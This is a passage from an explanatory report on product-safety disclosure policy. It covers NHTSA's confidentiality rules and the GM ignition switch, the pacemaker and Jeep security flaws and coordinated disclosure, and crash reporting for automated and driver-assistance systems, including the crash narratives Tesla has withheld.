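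NHTSA's other reason for deciding confidentiality by category was its own workload. About 500 manufacturers report regularly, so individual requests would have come to around 2,000 a year, compared with the 450 or so it normally handled. The agency withholds information while a request is pending, so a backlog would have delayed the release of data that were not confidential. This argument supports deciding by category, but not making any particular category confidential, since making it public would have saved as much work. According to Public Citizen, the agency's 2002 proposal would have confirmed a long-standing presumption that complaints, warranty claims and property damage data did not qualify for Exemption 4. After manufacturers objected, NHTSA declared the complaints and warranty claims confidential in its 2003 rule.

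Public Citizen sued in 2004. In 2006 a federal judge held that NHTSA could make decisions by category but had not given the public proper notice of the ones it had made. The agency repeated the procedure and reached much the same result in 2007. *Argus Leader* dropped the competitive-harm test, which has probably made the categories easier to defend.

### The tyre makers' case for complete secrecy

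The Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represented tyre makers, joined the lawsuit because it thought the rule disclosed too much. It argued that the TREAD Act itself barred the release of nearly all early-warning data, including reports of deaths. If so, the data would fall under a different Freedom of Information Act exemption, Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure.

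The dispute was about a sentence in the TREAD Act that bars early-warning data from being "disclosed pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless the Secretary determines that disclosure will help to carry out the law on defect notices and remedies. Section 30167(b), an older provision, requires the Secretary to publish defect information without being asked, and provides that this duty is in addition to the requirements of the Freedom of Information Act.

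The association's best argument was that its opponents' reading made the new sentence redundant. Section 30167(b) already applied only when the Secretary had made the determination that the new sentence required, so limiting only disclosures under that section would have added nothing. The association concluded that Congress must have meant early-warning data to be disclosed under section 30167(b) or not at all.

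Public Citizen replied that the sentence limited only what the Secretary had to publish without a request and did not affect what the agency must release in response to one. A statute that overrides the Freedom of Information Act has to do so explicitly. The Department of Transportation, which Public Citizen was suing over the rest of the rule, agreed on this point.

In July 2008, a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel ruled against the tyre makers in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association* (Garland, 2008). Judge Merrick Garland wrote that the association's reading would add words such as "or not at all" that Congress had not written, and would deprive the phrase "pursuant to section 30167(b)" of any effect. He also doubted that the new sentence was redundant. A rule that the Secretary shall publish when a condition is met does not clearly forbid publishing when it is not, and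 the new sentence could have made that prohibition explicit. Congress might also have wanted to confirm that a decades-old provision covered the new data.

The association cited an exchange in the House in which Representative Ed Markey said that the information would "be treated as confidential" unless the Secretary found that disclosure would help public safety. Garland replied that the exchange did not mention the Freedom of Information Act. Senator John McCain had also put the exchange into the Senate record to rebut the charge that the bill would restrict the release of information.

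Finally, the tyre makers argued that early-warning data include allegations that may prove false, so people might blame a company's tyres for many more deaths than they had caused. Garland held that this was a matter for Congress. He contrasted the TREAD Act with the CPSC's Section 6(b), which applies to requests from the public because it covers the "public disclosure of any information".

The ruling opened the way for NHTSA to release reports of deaths, injuries and property damage. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agency had released no early-warning data in almost five years of collecting them, because of the lawsuits. The court did not decide whether the agency could keep complaints, warranty claims and field reports secret under Exemption 4.

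### The General Motors ignition switch

The General Motors (GM) case centred on an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and power steering and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM fitted the switch to the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other models.

GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch moved too easily, because a prototype had fallen short of the company's specification. The engineer in charge approved it anyway. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, employees, journalists and customers reported in 2004 and 2005 that their cars were stalling. GM considered a fix but decided that the problem was not a safety concern. It rejected a change to the key head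 that would have cost less than a dollar a car, sent dealers a bulletin with tips, and assured the public in June 2005 that the switch was safe.

By the spring of 2012, GM's investigators and some of its supervisors and lawyers knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags and might have contributed to several deaths. GM did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months. Staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, while they worked out how to present the problem. For about a year of that time, dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, and GM certified that the cars' ignition systems and keys met all safety standards.

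The first recall, in February 2014, covered about 700,000 vehicles. By March it covered more than 2 million. In an audit published the next year, the Department of Transportation's inspector general put the total for switches that could move unexpectedly at 8.7 million.

GM at first said it knew of 13 deaths, as Fortune (2015) reported, and it had acknowledged 15 by the time of the criminal charges in September 2015. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer GM hired to run its compensation fund, accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to CNNMoney (2015). The fund paid out $594.5 million. These were compensation decisions rather than engineering findings, but they suggest that GM's own count of deaths was far too low.

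GM forfeited $900 million to the government and accepted an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged it with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal material facts from NHTSA, but agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the terms. They treated the five-day deadline as having applied even though GM's recall process had not reached a decision, so a company cannot safely assume that keeping an investigation outside that process delays the deadline.

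### What NHTSA had on file

NHTSA had descriptions of the fault from 2003 onwards, so GM's silence doesn't fully explain the delay. According to DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015), before the recall the agency held 9,266 public complaints about the recalled models, about 15,600 field reports from GM and about 2,000 reports of death or injury, some 90 of which involved a death. Most of this material probably concerned other faults, but some of it described this one clearly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." Her car had switched itself off three times, and the dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault by knocking the keychain with his knee.

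One reason nobody brought these reports together is that they were filed under different headings. In 2005 an employee reported that his knee had stalled his Cobalt, and GM coded the report under engines and engine cooling. It coded a similar report about a Pontiac as electrical and a bulletin about the switch as steering. NHTSA's contractors entered one complaint about the ignition under headlight switches. The rule had only 24 codes for a car's more than 15,000 components and gave little guidance on how to use the codes.

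NHTSA came closest to identifying the ignition switch defect in 2007. A Wisconsin state trooper who had analysed a fatal crash in a 2005 Cobalt found that the key was in the accessory position. He searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints of Cobalts switching off while moving, and concluded that this was probably why the airbags had not inflated. GM sent his report to NHTSA but coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA staff members read the file, but neither noted the trooper's explanation. One of them, an airbag investigator, attributed the failure to the long interval between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's own crash investigators also named the switch as a possible cause, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed their report.

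That September a screener proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. A panel turned the proposal down in November and recorded no reason. Staff later explained that the panel had thought the airbags stayed shut because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The auditors called this a flawed understanding of the technology. The airbag investigator had also found that complaints about these cars were about as frequent as those about similar models. The agency's head of enforcement, who was not at the meeting, thought the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The screener was assigned to watch the problem, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over.

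In 2011, the early-warning data pointed to a possible problem with the Cobalt. NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints from the public but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. Congress had hoped the TREAD Act would provide roughly this kind of warning, but it did not lead to an investigation. From 2012, GM sent most of its field reports in a newer Microsoft Word format that the agency's software could not read, and staff noticed only after the recall. They had reviewed one of the 13 airbag reports from the previous two years that auditors thought might concern the ignition switch.

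The audit found broader weaknesses in the early-warning system. NHTSA ran several statistical tests on the data without working out what results to expect if no defect existed, so it could not tell a real trend from chance. Its investigative chiefs thought the aggregate data were of little use because manufacturers coded similar events differently. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire" in their reports. The agency could inspect company records but had never done so, and the director of the defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". One car maker admitted in October 2014 that it had left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports. The audit did not name the company, but the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies it as Honda.

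### Could outsiders have found the fault?

The trooper is the best evidence that they could. Using a wrecked car and a public website, he found an explanation that the specialists missed when they had his report in front of them. But the public complaints were online for a decade without leading to a recall on their own. The trooper knew what to look for because he had seen where the key was. Someone reading 9,266 complaints without that clue might have done no better than NHTSA.

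If the private data had been public, the quarterly totals of complaints and warranty claims would probably have helped very little, since even NHTSA's investigators could not learn much from them. The copies of field reports could have helped more. The agency's staff considered those from outside dealerships the most important early-warning data, and at least two of them described a knee hitting the keys. An engineer working for a victim's family could have searched them for that detail and found the company's own employees reporting the fault. Some field reports contain a technician's analysis of what went wrong, which competitors might want to read, but NHTSA could redact that part and release the rest.

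The tyre makers' fear that people will misread the data applies less to cars, because production numbers for light vehicles are public. Readers can check whether a model has many injury reports simply because it sold well. Publishing reports of deaths and injuries might also make the honor system more reliable, because lawyers could check whether a manufacturer had reported their clients' claims.

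The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues that NHTSA should at least have opened an investigation, which would have warned the public and let the agency demand more information from GM. The existing secrecy rules would have allowed this. NHTSA's work before it opens an investigation is not public, so owners could not know that it had considered one in 2007 and decided against it. A public list of suspected defects, like the FDA's list of drug signals, might have shown drivers, and the trooper, that the agency was already asking why Cobalt airbags failed.

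### A small office with a large caseload

In 2015 the defects office had 13 people reviewing incoming data, 20 investigating and 8 overseeing recalls, for about 265 million vehicles on American roads. It received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. One employee screened them all first, using roughly half his working time. If he worked an eight-hour day, he had about 44 seconds for each. He passed about 10% to eight other screeners, three of whom handled airbag cases without airbag training.

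A small staff also affects which cases become public. About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 ended in recalls, and one division chief worried that opening too many investigations that didn't lead to recalls would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. Screeners learned to propose only the cases most likely to succeed. In 2013 the office declined 32 of 56 proposed investigations of light vehicles and did not document a justification for 18 of those refusals.

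The inspector general made 17 recommendations, including checks on the accuracy of early-warning data, outside reviews of the statistics and written reasons for declining to investigate. NHTSA accepted all of them. In October 2016 the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee asked about NHTSA's progress on each one, and the inspector general replied the following month (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016).

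## Security flaws in pacemakers and cars, where a warning can help an attacker

Most product warnings are harmless to publish. News that babies have died in a sloping sleeper doesn't help anyone hurt another baby. A security flaw is different because an attacker has to know about it to exploit it. A notice that strangers can reprogram a pacemaker therefore informs potential attackers as well as patients. A true fact whose publication could help someone cause harm is called an information hazard, and AI findings that could aid misuse raise the same worry.

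Security researchers usually manage this risk through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and publishes once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. The researchers who found flaws in Jeeps in the mid-2010s largely did this, but those who found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart implants did not.

### St. Jude Medical's heart implants

St. Jude made pacemakers, which correct a slow heartbeat, and implantable defibrillators, which can also shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. A home transmitter called Merlin@home read data from the implant by radio and sent it to the doctor.

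MedSec, a health care security research firm, examined several manufacturers' implants and took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters published a report on the flaws in St. Jude Medical's devices. The report cited a Chicago cardiologist, Hemal Nayak, who was telling his patients to unplug their transmitters and would not implant St. Jude's devices until the company fixed them. It disclosed that Nayak was MedSec's medical adviser and sat on its board. Muddy Waters also predicted that St. Jude would lose up to half its revenue (Fornell, 2016, *Market Report Calls Into Question St. Jude Medical EP Device Safety, Cybersecurity*).

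St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. The company called the report false and misleading (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*) and later sued for defamation. Independent researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed the report and concluded that it was flawed and did not prove that the vulnerabilities existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). In October, experts hired for the other side backed the report's claims (Lincoln Daily News, *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart*). Both sides had money at stake. St. Jude had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion.

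On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that the flaws were real in a notice reproduced in *Class 1 Recall* (Payne, 2017). An unauthorised person could alter the transmitter and use it to reprogram an implant, which might drain the implant's battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. The FDA had no reports of harm to patients. St. Jude had a software patch ready that day, which the transmitter would install automatically if the patient kept it plugged in and connected.

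That was the opposite of Nayak's advice. A patient who had unplugged the transmitter in August would have lost home monitoring and not received the patch until plugging it back in.

#### What the company already knew

Three months later, the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, cited violations at the factory. It revealed that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated 2 April 2014, but had not accurately carried its findings into its own risk ratings. St. Jude rated the remaining risks as acceptable, although the assessment had found several of them inadequately controlled. The assessment had also found that an attacker could exploit a defibrillator feature meant for emergency access. St. Jude listed this feature as a safeguard and never assessed it as a hazard.

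The letter also criticised the company for releasing the transmitter patch before approving the internal request for a correction, and without confirming that its checks on the patch were complete. The FDA had reviewed the patch, so patients had some protection, but the episode suggests that pressure for a quick fix can lead a company to skip steps.

#### The pacemaker recall

The January patch changed the transmitters but not the implants. Abbott recalled the pacemakers themselves at the end of August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report. The recall covered about 465,000 devices in the United States, according to both the FDA's notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, and Mezher (2017), *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*. It consisted of a software update that a doctor or nurse could install in about three minutes without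 surgery. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers.

The update itself carried risks. In Abbott's earlier experience, 0.161% of updates had failed and left the old software in place, 0.023% had lost the device's settings, and 0.003% had stopped the device working altogether. If every affected pacemaker had received the update and failed at those rates, about 750 would have kept the old software, about 107 would have lost their settings and about 14 would have stopped working. Doctors had to weigh these small risks against the risk of an attack, which nobody could measure. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, the FDA suggested doing the update where a temporary pacemaker was available.

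The update for the defibrillators came even later. The FDA announced it on 17 April 2018, according to the American Hospital Association (2018), almost 20 months after the Muddy Waters report. By then Abbott had settled its case against the short seller, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

#### What the notices held back

A Department of Homeland Security team published a more technical advisory on the same day as each of the first two FDA notices. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, now hosts both advisories.

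| Notice | What it disclosed | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, January 2017 | The possible harm to patients, the role of the transmitter, the patch | How to carry out an attack; that other security problems remained |
| Homeland Security, January 2017 | The type of weakness, its severity score, the models, the skill an attacker would need, and that other problems remained | What the other problems were and which devices had them |
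| FDA, August 2017 | The possible harm, the number of pacemakers, the update and its failure rates | How to carry out an attack; that the defibrillators would need an update too |
| Homeland Security, August 2017 | Three weaknesses, their severity scores, and that someone had publicly demonstrated an attack | A working method of attack |

CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) stated only that the company was working with the government on "additional security issues". Fortune (2017) could not immediately reach the company or the agencies about them. These issues probably included the pacemaker flaws. CISA's August advisory, *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), credited those flaws to MedSec, whose findings were already public in some form.

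The agencies mostly disclosed consequences and remedies but withheld methods. This seems sensible, since a patient needs to know what could happen and what to do about it but doesn't need a description of the attack. Withholding the existence of unfixed flaws is harder to justify. Someone choosing a new pacemaker in the spring of 2017 might have wanted to know that the available models would need another update, and Muddy Waters had already told potential attackers that the implants were worth examining. The FDA also did not always withhold unfixed flaws. Its warning letter, which is on its website, briefly names the defibrillators' emergency-access weakness and is dated a year before the defibrillators got their update.

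### The Jeep recall

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, found they could remotely take control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system. They shared their work with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, over nine months before publishing, according to Electronic Design's *Car-Hacked! Flaw in Jeep Revealed*.

The company already knew about the flaw. Its American arm, FCA US (2015), stated in a chronology filed with NHTSA that an outside firm's security test had revealed it in January 2014. The company's supplier started work on improvements at once, and some reached new cars that July. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models got nothing until 16 July 2015, about 18 months after the test, when the company released a software update that they or a dealer could install. The company's notice to owners mentioned improved security but did not explain that hackers had been able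 to control parts of the car (Fortune, 2015).

On 21 July, *Wired* magazine published an account by one of its writers, who had agreed to drive the Jeep while Miller and Valasek attacked it remotely. They cut the engine on a motorway and badly frightened him. NHTSA asked for a recall the same day. On 23 July the mobile network that served the cars blocked the long-range route into them, without owners having to do anything. The company agreed the same day to recall about 1.4 million vehicles.

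FCA US did not accept that the flaw was a safety defect in the legal sense, and said it was acting out of "an abundance of caution". Rappler reported that the company also said manipulating a vehicle remotely without authorisation was a crime. But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, FCA US stated that a safety defect existed and that intruders could have distracted the driver and caused a crash.

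The disagreement matters because, if a flaw that nobody has exploited isn't a defect, the five-day period for reporting to NHTSA never begins. The company had no complaints, field reports, warranty claims or injuries connected with the flaw, and knew of no attack outside research. NHTSA's early-warning data could not have revealed the flaw, because it covers only problems that have already occurred. The FDA's adverse event reports for pacemakers have the same limitation. Regulators therefore depend heavily on researchers and manufacturers' own tests to find security flaws.

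Coordinated disclosure worked fairly well for the Jeep, but owners had little time to install the fix. It had been available for only five days when *Wired* published, and each owner had to install it or visit a dealer, so most of the cars were probably still vulnerable. Two days after publication, the network's block closed the long-range route. It also protected some Jeep Renegades that the company did not realise were affected until 3 August, as a second FCA US (2015) chronology shows. An agreed publication date protects people better if it allows time for them to install the fix as well as for the company to write it.

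### The FDA's rules for device security

On 28 December 2016, twelve days before its first notice about St. Jude, the FDA published its main guidance on security flaws in devices already on sale. The guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), asks manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy, which includes acknowledging researchers' reports. A House committee later praised this advice as a model, according to Citeline's *US Lawmakers Praise FDA Tips On Coordinated Vulnerability Programs For Device Cybersecurity*.

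The guidance also sets out when a manufacturer has to tell the FDA that it is correcting a flaw. The company considers how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. If the remaining risk to patients is acceptably low, the agency calls it "controlled", and the company can issue an update without a special report. If the risk is "uncontrolled", the law requires a report, but the FDA does not intend to enforce this when four conditions hold:

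1. The company knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells its customers and users about it, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan to fix it.
3. Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, tests the fix and distributes it.
4. It actively takes part in an organisation through which device makers share information about security threats, and gives that organisation the notices it sends to customers.

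Under this rule, users are supposed to be notified within 30 days, up to a month before the fix is due, and the notice has to describe the flaw and its possible effects. The guidance uses an invented example of a device with no software fix yet to explain why early notice can be safe. The manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which protects patients at once, and distributes a patch within 60 days.

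The relaxed reporting rule gives manufacturers an incentive to act quickly but reduces what the public can see. A company that meets the conditions can correct a dangerous flaw without filing the usual correction report, though makers of the highest-risk devices must still describe it in their annual reports to the agency. Members of the sharing organisations can also ask the government to protect what they submit from release under the Freedom of Information Act and from use in lawsuits. The guidance is not binding, and companies can still choose to report.

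St. Jude would have missed the deadlines by a long way. The transmitter patch came 137 days after the Muddy Waters report, the pacemaker update 369 days after it and the defibrillator update 600 days after it. Part of that delay may have been unavoidable, since a faulty update to an implant can kill the patient and the FDA had to approve the change. The delays are even longer if counted from the 2014 assessment.

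#### The duties Congress added in 2022

Congress turned some of this advice into law in December 2022, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to anyone seeking the FDA's permission to sell a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the company must:

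- submit a plan to monitor and deal with flaws found after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure;
- supply updates on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

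The FDA issued its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February 2026. It differs only slightly from the June 2025 version it replaced, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The FDA reads the law broadly, so a device with a USB port counts as able to connect to the internet even if the manufacturer never intended it to connect. The disclosure plan can cover flaws the manufacturer finds as well as those outsiders report.

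The guidance recommends that when an outside firm tests a device's security, the manufacturer send the FDA the original report and explain any findings it has decided not to act on. If that had been the practice in 2014, the agency could have compared St. Jude's risk ratings with the assessment they were based on. The guidance also recommends giving users security information, including the list of software components, but suggests that manufacturers may want to make some of it available only to users, for example through an online portal. A hospital could then learn which of its devices contain a faulty component without the company publishing details that could help attackers.

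Section 524B sets no number of days for a fix, so the 30-day and 60-day periods still exist only in the 2016 guidance. The section applies when a company seeks the FDA's permission to sell or change a device, so it does little for an older implant whose manufacturer is not seeking permission for either.

### Whether to publish before a fix exists

The case for early publication is strongest when a manufacturer has known about a flaw and done little. St. Jude had its assessment for nearly 29 months before Muddy Waters published, and began a pilot release of the transmitter patch 104 days later. Public exposure was probably the main reason the company then moved faster, although the FDA had also published draft security guidance in January 2016.

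The Jeep case suggests that a company may also act when it knows publication is coming. FCA US had improved new cars in 2014 without any public pressure but did not offer an update for older cars until days before the *Wired* article. The company said it had bundled several improvements into a single release, which is possible, but the timing suggests the coming article may have played a part. If a publication deadline can prompt as much effort as a surprise disclosure, researchers have less reason to publish without warning the company. Valasek told PBS that another reason to publish was that more researchers needed to work on the problem.

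Early publication can also give users a choice, but how much it helps depends on the product. A driver can postpone a trip or visit a dealer, and a patient awaiting an implant can ask for another brand. A patient who already has an implant cannot stop using it as a parent can stop using a sleeper. In 2016, the only thing these patients could easily do was unplug the transmitter, which the FDA later advised against.

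The main argument against early publication is that someone may attack before a fix exists. In both cases the authorities and the companies knew of no attack outside research, even though hundreds of thousands of pacemakers went without an update for a year after the report. That is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because both attacks took considerable skill, and no ready-made attack code was public a year after the Muddy Waters report. An attack might also have gone unnoticed. St. Jude had recalled many of its defibrillators in October 2016 because a battery fault could drain them early, and a deliberately drained battery could have looked much the same.

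Muddy Waters' financial motive is a reason for caution, but it did not make the firm's central claim false. A short seller profits from alarm, so it has reason to exaggerate and little reason to warn the company first, because a quiet fix would remove the chance to profit. The recall Muddy Waters had predicted had still not happened when the FDA confirmed the flaws in January, as Mezher (2017) noted in *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*. But St. Jude, with a $25 billion sale pending, had an equally strong reason to deny everything. Until the FDA reported its own findings, 137 days after the accusation, patients had to decide which of two financially interested parties to believe.

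## Crash reports from automated driving

NHTSA already has a disclosure rule for one kind of AI product, the software that drives cars or helps people drive them. Since 2021, the companies behind this software have had to tell the agency about serious crashes within days of learning of them, and the agency publishes most of what they send. But a company may ask NHTSA to withhold three items in each report, including the description of what happened, and Tesla has done so for almost all the crashes it reports. In May 2026, Tesla released its descriptions of 17 Robotaxi crashes. In about half of them, another road user hit the Tesla.

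### Driver assistance and automated driving

NHTSA uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of automation. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention. Tesla sells two such systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD also needs an attentive driver.

Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, but it works only in certain conditions, such as one part of a city. A Level 5 system would work anywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis use automated driving systems. Tesla also reports its Robotaxis as automated driving systems, although a safety monitor was on board in all 17 crashes.

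### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version of the rule. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers such as Ford and Honda, developers of driverless vehicles such as Nuro, and parts suppliers such as Bosch.

A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. It also counts if the driver tried to switch the system on during that period and failed.

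| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with someone outside a car, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle that needs towing | 5 calendar days | No report needed for this alone |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report needed |

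The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, and notice can come from a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts, so it cannot put off the deadline by delaying a decision, as it can with a defect report. A company that reports late or incompletely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

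NHTSA could not get this information from its quarterly early-warning data. Those data omit deaths that have not led to a claim or allegation, and they do not show whether a car had an automated system.

### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and mostly reduced paperwork. It extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. The longer deadline therefore seems to have done little harm.

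The amendment also ended most duplicate reports. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators (2021), had complained that a single crash could produce four reports, one from the carmaker and one each from the suppliers of the camera, the radar and the processors. NHTSA later agreed that duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319.

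Other changes removed crashes from the data. Companies no longer report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, or an automated-driving crash in which another vehicle caused minor damage. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore result from the new criteria.

### The three fields a company can withhold

NHTSA posts the reports as data files and updates them monthly. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists their contents, including the company, the model, the month, the type of road and what the car hit. The agency removes personal details, such as the day of the crash and part of the vehicle identification number.

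The order warns companies that NHTSA will publish almost everything on the form and "is providing no assurance to you to the contrary". The agency cited *Argus Leader*, the 2019 decision that made a company's expectation of privacy central to Exemption 4. A company that has read this warning can hardly argue later that it expected, say, the speed of its car to stay private. But the order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields:

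- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the company designed the system to work;
- the narrative, a written account of the crash.

To claim confidentiality for a field, the company ticks a box beside it. For the narrative, it must also bracket the particular words it considers confidential. It then sends NHTSA a separate request with its reasons. Under the order, claims should be "narrowly tailored", but once a company files a proper request, the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel makes a decision. Even a weak claim can therefore keep information from the public until then.

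### The Robotaxi narratives

Until May 2026, Tesla claimed the whole narrative as confidential in every report on its Robotaxis. Other operators, including Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, published detailed accounts. Torque News, a car news site, counted 697 Waymo reports with full explanations and 18 Tesla reports with none. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* counts 17 Tesla crashes. The files can contain more than one report on the same crash, which may explain the difference.

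Tesla then filed new versions of its old reports with the narratives visible. According to Electrek, which covers electric cars, the 17 crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, all in Austin. They fall into these groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was stopped | 8 |
| The system drove into a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 5 |
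| A remote operator took control and drove into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| Uneven pavement burst a tyre, which then touched the kerb | 1 |

The first group includes the only crash that sent anyone to hospital, in which an SUV rear-ended a Tesla creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way to traffic. The safety monitor later reported pain. In the second group, the system hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. These five low-speed collisions suggest that the system had trouble judging the space around the car, which nobody could have learned from the redacted versions.

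The narratives also show that the other fields can mislead. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, a copy of one of Tesla's updated reports, lists a January 2026 crash at 9 mph with the automated system "verified engaged". According to the narrative, the safety monitor had asked for help, and a remote operator had taken control of the stopped car. Electrek's summary adds that the operator drove it into a construction barricade. Without the narrative, a reader would assume that the automated system had driven into something. The crash is still worrying, but the problem lies with Tesla's remote operators.

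Tesla has published at least one narrative since then. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* describes a car in Houston that hit a hidden tree stump in May 2026 while a remote operator was helping it out of a dead-end road.

All of these accounts are Tesla's own. NHTSA reproduces what companies submit, and it warns that first reports may contain unverified or incomplete information.

### Driver-assistance crashes

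Tesla has not made the same change for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, updated in October 2026, found that the company still withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, as it had in August, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Tesla's reports, on nearly 4,000 crashes, made up about 85% of the industry's total, so most of the public data on driver-assistance crashes has no description of the crash. Electrek made these counts itself from NHTSA's files and campaigns for Tesla to stop the redactions, but the difference between the companies is too large for small errors to explain.

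Crash reports can still reveal details missing from police and press accounts. On 20 May 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Clute, Texas, left the road, went through a park fence, hit an empty swimming pool and caught fire, killing its 23-year-old driver. The police thought he had probably had a medical emergency, and neither they nor the local press mentioned driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* matched the crash to a report from Tesla, which listed the system as "verified engaged" and the speed before the crash as 104 mph.

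| Question | What the public report on the Clute crash contains |
|---|---|
| Was driver assistance on? | Yes, verified by Tesla |
| How fast was the car going? | 104 mph, on a road classed as a street |
| Does Tesla have data from the car? | Yes |
| Was it Autopilot or Full Self-Driving? | Withheld |
| Was the car in conditions the system was designed for? | Withheld |
| What did the driver and the system do? | Withheld |

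Electrek considered several explanations, including a medical emergency in which the driver pressed the accelerator involuntarily. That would fit the police theory and the speed, since the software doesn't normally reach 104 mph on such a street. Under the order, "engaged" can describe a system that was on 20 seconds before the impact but off at the moment of the crash, so the word doesn't establish whether the software was driving at impact. The narrative might resolve that question in a sentence or two.

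Even so, redacted reports have been useful. By October 2026 Electrek had matched nine of them to fatal crashes that police and reporters had described without mentioning driver assistance. Press coverage of one crash, in Ohio, had not identified the car as a Tesla. The matching is possible because the reports still include the city, the month and the time of day. It takes a lot of work for each crash and can't show what the software did.

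NHTSA sees the full narratives and relies on them. In its review of Autopilot, it examined 510 crashes that Tesla had reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023. It worked mainly from Tesla's narratives and also used video and logs for some crashes.

### Tesla's reasons for secrecy

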